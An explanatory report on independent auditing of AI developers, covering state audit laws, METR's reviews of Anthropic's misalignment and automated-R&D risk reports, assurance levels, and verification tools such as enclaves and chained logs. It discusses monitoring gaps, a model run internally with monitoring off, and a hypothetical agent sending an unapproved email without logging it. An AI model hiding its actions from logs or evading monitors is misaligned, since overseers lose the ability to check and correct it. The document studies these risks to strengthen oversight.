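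The third test prevents a developer from avoiding audits by choosing a federal scheme that requires only disclosure. It requires the federal audit to cover risk assessments and incident reports, but it doesn't mention checking whether the company follows its own framework. A lenient agency could therefore accept a scheme in which auditors reviewed Lowick's risk estimates and never asked about the cancelled trial. But an auditor under a qualifying federal scheme would have to check incident reporting, which the Illinois audit leaves out.

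### California's register of auditors

The California Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis describes seven bills on frontier models, health care, chatbots and automated decisions from the 2025–26 session that at some stage would have required independent audits. None had yet become law with that requirement. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards auditors apply and how they are held to account. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that begin to set those rules.

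California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law.

Auditors must give the state their names, their qualifications, the laws under which they audit, and a description of their procedures and standards. They may remove trade secrets from the description. They don't have to pass an examination or show a minimum amount of experience. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

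Auditors face more demanding duties after registration. An auditor may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and may not review its own work. It may not assign anyone to the audit who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bans only seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while the audit is under way, so an auditor can give a favorable report and apply to the client as soon as the audit ends.

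Each report must include the audit's scope, the results and supporting evidence, and a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. If a registered auditor examined Calder's triage software but saw only written policies, her report would have to disclose that. However, she has to give the report only to Calder. The law doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state, so Calder could advertise the audit without disclosing its limitations.

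California also requires registered auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. This could help in Illinois, where developers may forbid copying. Suppose one firm audits Lowick's framework under both states' laws in 2029. If Lowick didn't let the firm remove or copy anything, the firm couldn't keep the evidence California requires, so Lowick would have to relax its restrictions or find a way to store the evidence for the auditor. An audit of compliance with Illinois law alone would probably fall outside the California rules.

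Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. Unlike Illinois, California can remove an auditor from the register, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the fault, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements for reports and independence if their reports cover the required subjects and they follow their profession's rules. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy. Accountants have long-standing rules on independence and a regulator that can discipline them. But a board used to dealing with misstated accounts may find it hard to judge whether an auditor understood a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

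### California's voluntary verification organisations

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher status for some auditors. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they qualify. It must also write procedures for suspending designated organisations, for instance over conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

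The agency has to "consider" whether an applicant has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law's definition of independence is close to the one in the EU code of practice, but the EU code rules out "financial, operational, or management dependence" and California mentions only operational and management dependence. For financial independence, California relies on a payment rule like the one in Illinois, which lets companies pay assessors reasonable market rates but not tie payment to the results. A small organisation that earned most of its income from Lowick could satisfy this rule and still be afraid to lose Lowick as a client. The agency can close this gap when it writes the criteria, by capping the share of income that may come from one client.

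The law expressly doesn't require a developer to hire one of these organisations, or to undergo any audit, as a condition of operating in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary. It also claims that the law carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert group by establishing third-party evaluations. However, the law establishes a group of people who could do the evaluations if asked, not the evaluations themselves.

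Earlier drafts gave companies a stronger reason to ask for an audit. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one would have let private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Courts would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the person suing proved otherwise. Certifiers compete for clients, so this could have rewarded companies for choosing the most lenient one. In the final law, an audit under one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Lowick could show a jury its assessment, but the other side could point out how little the assessor had tested.

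The scheme may be useful outside California. Illinois developers need a competent auditor from 2028, and a firm designated by California would have passed an official examination of its skills and conflicts of interest. Illinois could require this designation by amending a single sentence of its law.

### Should the auditors come before the standards?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills in their earlier forms. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. According to a summary by Citizen Portal, a Chamber witness told a hearing that the bill was "premature" and that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust".

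The enacted law supports part of this objection. Auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so where none exist, two auditors can examine the same company by different methods and both comply. Registered auditors must also display their registration number on all advertisements. A hospital that sees "California-registered AI auditor" may assume that the state has tested the firm's competence, because the notice to the contrary is on the state's website rather than in the advertisement.

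The Chamber also objected to an earlier version of SB 813 that would have had a seven-member state commission write the standards. It argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. Legislators dropped the commission and told the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

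The Chamber's position is consistent, since a company can reasonably want standards first and want experienced bodies to write them. But this would be slow, and when the EU took the same approach for high-risk systems, it had to postpone its rules by 16 months because the standards were late. As with the deleted SB 53 clause, an auditor would not need agreed standards to check whether Lowick had kept its promises.

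A register could also help to produce standards. Auditors will have to describe their procedures to the state, and the working groups could compare these descriptions to find methods that several firms already use. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". But California's register won't start for more than two years, and frontier models will change a great deal in that time.

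### What could displace the state laws

CIO Dive reported that OpenAI welcomed the California laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. The most detailed federal proposal so far is the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released it for comment as a discussion draft in June 2026.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verification organisations, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and discipline them. A large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year to check whether it complied with the law and whether its framework was adequate. The centre could refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement.

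On paper, these audits would be stronger than Illinois's. They would be twice as frequent, a regulator would license the auditor and receive the results, and developers would have to provide access to staff as well as documents. An auditor who could judge whether a framework is adequate could also criticise a promise of "appropriate testing", whereas an Illinois auditor might only confirm that Lowick had kept that promise.

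The draft pairs these audits with a freeze on state AI laws. If Congress enacted both, the Illinois deemed-compliance clause might never matter, because the freeze would suspend the state's requirements whether or not Illinois considered the federal audits equivalent. The effect on safety would depend on how soon the federal audits began. Congress could freeze state laws at once and give the centre several years to write its licensing rules, and developers would face no compulsory audit in the meantime.

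In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for compulsory third-party tests of frontier models, which he compared to aircraft. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's accompanying framework would require developers to engage independent evaluators within six months of a law's enactment.

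Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report and would have to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. This would address the weakness in Illinois, where the developer decides what to remove from the auditor's report before publishing it. The framework also suggests pooled or government funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. Anthropic would be among the companies under review, so it has an interest in rules that it can already meet, but these provisions would reduce its control over what outsiders write about it.

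None of these federal proposals has become law. Anthropic's proposal would not by itself override the Illinois Act, because a developer can normally obey both a federal law and a stricter state one. If Congress enacted the proposal, Illinois would have to decide whether a published review of a risk report is equivalent to an audit of compliance. A freeze would take that decision away from Illinois. Because Illinois doesn't require an audit before 2028, Congress has until the end of 2027 to stop the first one.

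## Outside reviews of AI companies' own safety claims

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so for now an independent reviewer can read an American AI company's internal safety evidence only if the company agrees. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's safety reports since October 2025, and the terms have changed a good deal between reviews.

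### A company that sets its own threshold

In a safety framework, a company typically sets a level of danger and promises extra precautions once a model reaches it. The company also designs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the framework afterwards.

Suppose Lowick, the invented AI company, promises tighter security if a model doubles novices' success rate on a set of laboratory tasks. Ten of 50 volunteers succeed without the model and 19 of 50 succeed with it, which is 1.9 times as many. Lowick concludes that the model is below the threshold, although one more success would have reached it. With the next model, 22 volunteers succeed. Lowick's scientists point out that most of these volunteers couldn't have completed the harder steps that follow, and the company raises the threshold from double to triple. Both decisions may be right, and Lowick may publish both, but everyone who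 made them works for a company that loses money when a launch is late.

Companies need to revise their frameworks because they wrote the early ones before anyone knew how quickly models would improve or which tests would work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the changes to the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since the previous report. They include new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the reports are redacted and reviewed.

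### What Anthropic promised about outside review

In 2025, Homewood and colleagues noted that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had "already committed to commissioning" third-party reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which replaced version 2.2 in early 2026, has softer wording on outside review of the company's new risk reports. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of these reports.

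A review of a risk report considers whether the company's models are dangerous, which is a bigger question than whether its staff followed a policy. But a company that commits to commissioning a review and doesn't do it has broken its word, while a company can work towards a practice for years without breaking its word. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows Anthropic closely, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

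Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. The framework's name suggests that Anthropic wrote it to meet legal duties such as California's. If so, a legally required audit might check Anthropic only against the weaker document.

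Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a good reason not to fix thresholds and test methods years ahead, but a weaker reason to loosen a promise of outside review, because a company can invite a reviewer regardless of which tests it ends up using. The best defence of the softer wording is probably that nobody could yet carry out a comprehensive review, so Anthropic couldn't honestly promise one.

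### METR's review of the misalignment section

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers. The first is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

Anthropic builds this case from eight claims, which fall into four groups:

- **Ability.** The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
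- **Misalignment.** The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed is "very unlikely". Misalignment that appears only in certain situations would do little harm on average.
- **Safeguards.** Monitoring and other measures are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the known and situational kinds, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the hidden, pervasive kind.
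- **Completeness.** Anthropic has considered the right threats, and the risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can't count as independent when the question is whether Claude is trustworthy.

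Anthropic engaged METR to review one section of its Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on the internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete, so they could not have found an embarrassing incident if Anthropic's staff had left it out.

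Anthropic admits publicly that its monitoring doesn't cover all of its AI agents' work and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. It describes the specific weaknesses only in the internal version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. This is a sensible precaution, since a misaligned model could use such a list.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

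Rough arithmetic shows that the agreement and the criticism are compatible. A catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, able to do great harm covertly, and not stopped by the safeguards. The risk is roughly the product of the three probabilities. The figures below are invented.

| | Misaligned | Able to do it | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, weak model | 1% | 1% | 20% | 0.002% |
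| Sceptic, weak model | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Optimist, strong model | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Sceptic, strong model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The sceptic's estimate is 50 times the optimist's in both cases. Both can call the risk low for a weak model, so it hardly matters who is right about alignment and monitoring, but for a strong model they disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is one in twenty. Readers can therefore infer little about Anthropic's next few models from METR's agreement, which becomes less reassuring as the models improve.

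The public couldn't have learned this from Anthropic's report alone. Readers of the public version know that passages are missing but can't tell whether they would be comforting or worrying. METR had read them and could say that they made the monitoring look worse, without revealing how to defeat it. METR also identified which part of the argument it found convincing, whereas Anthropic had presented ability, alignment and safeguards as separate reasons for confidence.

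Anthropic chose the reviewer, decided what the reviewer could see, and could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues write that they made only minor changes to wording, clarity and method after Anthropic's feedback, and changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's willingness to let such a critical review appear is some evidence of good faith. But if another company vetoed a review, the public might never learn that it existed, so published reviews may be more favorable than reviews as a whole.

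### How the terms changed

METR had more access a year earlier. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft of the report and an internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. Early in 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared five passages that it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. Without a rule on access, a company can give a reviewer less access for a third review than it gave for the first.

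Outside review has still changed what Anthropic publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument, made in a February report, that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. It released both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them, which let readers see what METR had said before the company responded.

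On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published its misalignment review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get "employee-like access". Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the older terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can still require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

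Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has reached the top one. In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. A report described as "independently reviewed" could have been reviewed at any of the three tiers.

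The first results of deeper access came in November, with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had shared a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data with METR. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from models as of 15 July, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". A company is badly placed to make this kind of judgement about itself, because crossing its own threshold affects its plans.

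In a parallel report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI accounted for much of the increase. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR's staff disagreed with one another on some points, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. METR could still say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the report's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

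### Four levels of assurance

Outside reviews vary so much that they need different labels. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much a reader can rely on their conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
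| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little, though the company might still be able to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough evidence to rule out deception on any point that matters | Nothing that the company could use to mislead the auditor materially | Not yet feasible |

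Auditors' access could include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies because testing a single component can give misleading results. For example, a model may pass every safety test while the company runs a more powerful one internally with its monitoring switched off. They also want auditors to share the full report with the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, even if the public sees only a redacted version.

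METR's October review belongs at the bottom of AAL-1, or perhaps just below it. Its subject was broad, since Anthropic's argument covers monitoring and internal use as well as the model, but METR took all its evidence from one company document and ran no tests for the review. The 2025 review fits AAL-1 better because it included interviews and written answers.

The November review falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR studied a question about the whole of Anthropic, using months of internal data and interviews, and made its own estimate of how fast the company was improving its models. However, Anthropic supplied the data and could redact any non-public information. METR staff also helped write the scale, so another organisation would be better placed to grade the review.

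### Reviewing whether a company follows its framework

METR judged whether Anthropic's arguments were good enough. A company can have a good argument and still break its own rules, so Homewood and colleagues propose a separate third-party compliance review, which checks only whether the company follows its rules. They describe three versions that a company could adopt voluntarily.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
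|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an evaluation firm such as METR | The same, with experts in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself, such as organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice, and technical systems such as code and monitoring |
| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn it into a short list of checks | Turn it into a full list of checks |
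| Published | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key stakeholders | The summary, with details for key stakeholders |
| If the company has broken the framework | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | As needed | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Other possible reviewers include law firms, consultancies, security auditors and specialist AI auditors, but each has a weakness. An accounting firm knows how to sample records but may not understand a biology trial, while an evaluation firm understands the trial but may have little experience with sampling records.

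These versions would treat the biology trial that Lowick promised and then cancelled very differently. Under the minimalist version, an accountant only reads the framework and the organisation chart and sees that Lowick has a head of biological safety. Lowick can then truthfully announce that a Big Four firm has reviewed its compliance. Under the more ambitious version, the reviewer turns the promise into a check, such as "a trial report exists for each major release and is dated before it". Lowick fails this check immediately, and an interview with the head of safety may reveal who cancelled the trial. The comprehensive version would also let the reviewer search Lowick's systems for the volunteers' test sessions, in case somebody wrote a report without running the trial.

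A reviewer could also rate how mature each of the company's processes is. This suits promises that are hard to assess with a yes or no, but a good average could hide a missing trial. Homewood and colleagues add that staff sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, so a review may inform the board even if none of it is published. But employees may censor themselves if they expect their boss to see the reviewer's notes.

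The minimalist version would produce the weak assurance that critics of New York's hiring audits complain about. Homewood and colleagues offer it partly because it costs less. If a company chooses it, the public statement should specify what the reviewer saw, because a bare acknowledgement of the review would make an accountant's few hours reading an organisation chart look like a search of the test records.

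### Audits without auditors, and claims that nobody can check

Research on AI auditing has paid little attention to who does the auditing. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits of how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. More than half of the 58 did not explicitly name an auditor role. Almost two-thirds proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, which may explain some of the omissions, but a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify who should use it.

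Davis and colleagues compare these documents with aerospace, where audits must meet three conditions: an independent outside auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the possible fault. For example, checking for a fault in how an aircraft's systems interact requires testing the whole aircraft. METR's October review met the first condition only in part, since METR is a separate organisation but Anthropic held a veto. It fell well short of the third, because the possible fault lay in how models, monitors and staff interact, and METR had only a written description.

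The scoping review is a limited guide to AI auditing in general. The researchers searched in November 2024, before any of the METR reviews discussed here, and they excluded documents that examined only a model. They also left out the ISO and IEEE standards, some of which do specify an auditor's qualifications.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. For example, an auditor of Anthropic's claims can establish whether monitoring ran on a given day, but not whether safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop a kind of misalignment that nobody has observed.

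Cotra wants outsiders to investigate open questions as scientists do and to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster progress could join the debate. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one without being criticized. Cotra concedes that companies will still redact some material, and that METR itself didn't publish the prompts behind a recent investigation.

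Her doubt, like the objections to California's deleted audit clause, applies less strongly to compliance reviews, because "Lowick will run a trial with 30 volunteers" is a precise claim.

### Confidentiality, cost and too few reviewers

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. But a company's trade secrets can also be evidence about risk. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this had led to disputes and redactions. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

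Homewood and colleagues take the danger of leaks seriously, citing a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services found a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access the bank Capital One's cloud storage. Their remedies include vetting reviewers like employees, limiting each reviewer to certain files, logging what they read, and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room.

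Reviews also require staff time, legal work and fees, and some of these expenses are the same for a small company as for a large one, which is a good reason to start with the largest developers. According to Chan and Huamani, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although companies give it free use of their models. The number of companies it can review therefore depends on donations.

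The shortage of reviewers is the hardest objection to answer quickly. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He welcomed the arrangement but called it a pilot. He said some things will go unreviewed because the team has as much to read as an employee and must also design its own evaluations. Krell will judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic increases the number of embedded researchers as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week" and hoped other developers would copy it.

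Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia so that specialists can share the work, and an accreditation programme for new auditors. They also want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. These measures will take years, but in the meantime a small team could get more from its time by sampling. Each quarter, METR could pick one of Anthropic's eight claims at random, without telling the company in advance which one, and trace it back to the raw records. Anthropic's staff would then have a reason to keep good evidence for all eight.

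## Proving that a test was run: signed results and protected logs

A reviewer who traces a safety claim back to the raw records still has to trust those records, because the company under review wrote them. Suppose Lowick, the invented AI company, reports that its new model, Lowick 5, refused 98 per cent of the dangerous requests in a well-known test. A reader can't tell whether that model got that score on that test. Lowick may have tested a more cautious version than the one it sells, dropped the hardest questions, or tried 27 variants and published the best score. It may also have filed one version's score under another's name by mistake.

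### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, and even the smallest change gives a different one. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. Lowick can therefore publish the hash of its model weights without revealing the weights, and anyone who later obtains the file can check that it is the same one by recalculating the hash.

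A digital signature is a code that a signer produces for a particular document using a secret key. Anyone with the signer's public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document. If Lowick signs "model A, test B, 98 per cent", it can't change the score later without making the signature invalid, but it could have signed a false score.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, deals with that problem. This hardware runs a program in isolation and encrypts the program's memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip and certifies the matching public keys. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs a statement containing the hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the person checking the statement first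 sends a random number for the chip to include, so that no one can pass off an old statement as new. Engineers call this process remote attestation, but unlike a legal attestation, it has no signatory who answers for the statement.

### A test inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret. The auditor wants to keep the questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model on the answers. For Lowick 5, the test would work like this:

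1. The auditor writes the questions and the test code and agrees them with a regulator.
2. An enclave starts from publicly available software and creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a statement containing the hash of that software and the new public key.
3. Lowick and the auditor each check the chip's signature and compare the software's hash with the published one. Lowick then sends its weights, and the auditor its questions and code, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
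4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the test code from interfering with the rest of the software. It produces one overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.
6. When a customer uses Lowick 5, it runs in another enclave, which refuses to load any model whose hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its score.

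The customer can check, without seeing the weights or the test questions, that a genuine chip signed the result, that the chip was running the published software, and that the model answering her is the one that took the test.

The chip has to sign the score along with the two hashes. Otherwise, Lowick could publish a better score than the real one. Schnabl and colleagues write that the signed statement covers the score, but their pseudocode lists only the hashes at this step, so anyone who builds the system should check that the score is signed.

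### What the prototype cost

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies).

| | Enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
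| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the test in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU and took about 110 times as long. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much, but that figure matches the gap between an ordinary processor and a GPU, and the enclave adds another factor of 2.2. A test that generates a million tokens would cost $58 instead of $1.20, a negligible difference for a developer, but it would take more than six days instead of 83 minutes.

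The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. Their design lets an enclave do the compression and sign a statement that the small model came from the large one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. The uncompressed model on the GPU scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU, partly because of other differences in the set-up. If Lowick tested a compressed model for dangerous knowledge of biology and sold the full one, a genuine signed result could understate the danger.

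### A commercial model in a GPU enclave

Newer hardware removes most of the slowdown. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a GPU enclave in Google's cloud. The questions came from the private reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

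The researchers put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, citing Nvidia, which makes the GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives under 7 per cent for a small Llama model and almost nothing for a large one. However, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a delay that users would notice and a steady loss of throughput, and recommends measuring each model instead of assuming a single figure. Even so, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

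Code review is hard because each side may also want to keep its code secret. An enclave can confirm that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. In the Google pilot, however, some of Gemini's software used proprietary components that the team found too difficult to replace, so not all of the code could be checked this way, and AVERI went ahead knowing this.

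The security of an enclave also depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not conspiring against the user. In this pilot Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the enclave's report. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that this requires more trust in the company. AVERI's questions were still better protected than if it had sent them to Google's ordinary service, which would have received them in plain text. A pilot on another company's cloud, with somebody else verifying the report, would test the idea properly.

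Size is a further obstacle, because the largest models need many GPUs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that this protection did not yet extend beyond one GPU. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a newer set-up that also encrypts the links between GPUs. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of many machines.

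### How a chained log exposes a change

An enclave can only attest to a computation. Lowick's biology trial with 30 volunteers takes place mostly outside any computer, so an auditor has to rely on logs.

In a chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows a log of the trial, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer).

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
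|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trial opened with 30 volunteers | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Volunteer 14 completed the task | 7c1e | b209 |
| 3 | Trial closed, 11 of 30 completed the task | b209 | 4fd3 |

If a manager changes entry 2 to "Volunteer 14 failed the task", its hash becomes, say, e85a, but entry 3 still contains b209, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. A manager with full control of the log could rebuild the whole chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a log of this kind for AI agents, notes that only a copy of the latest hash held somewhere else would expose such a rewrite. If Lowick had emailed the final hash, "4fd3", to its auditor on the day the trial closed, she would notice that the rebuilt chain ended in a different hash.

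A chained log can also accommodate privacy rules. The log in *aiAuthZ* calculates each entry's hash from a digest of any personal data, so a company can delete the data later and still verify the chain. An employer could delete a rejected applicant's CV and still show that nobody had altered the record of her score.

### Events that nobody logged

The chain gives no protection if Lowick leaves something out from the start. If nobody had recorded volunteer 14's success, entry 3 would follow directly from entry 1, the total would be ten, and every hash would match.

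Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders, and the only record is the agent's own log. The log would be the same whether a person approved every email or the agent also sent an unapproved one and didn't log it. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so she can never properly confirm the claim. Signatures and chains don't help, because an unlogged email doesn't change them.

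To check an agent's log, an auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the log of the mail server that handles all its messages. In Zhao's constructed example, the agent's log is signed and passes verification but lists three emails, while the mail server's log lists four. Zhao also reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the logs that the software running AI agents kept about itself. A hash chain over those logs detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

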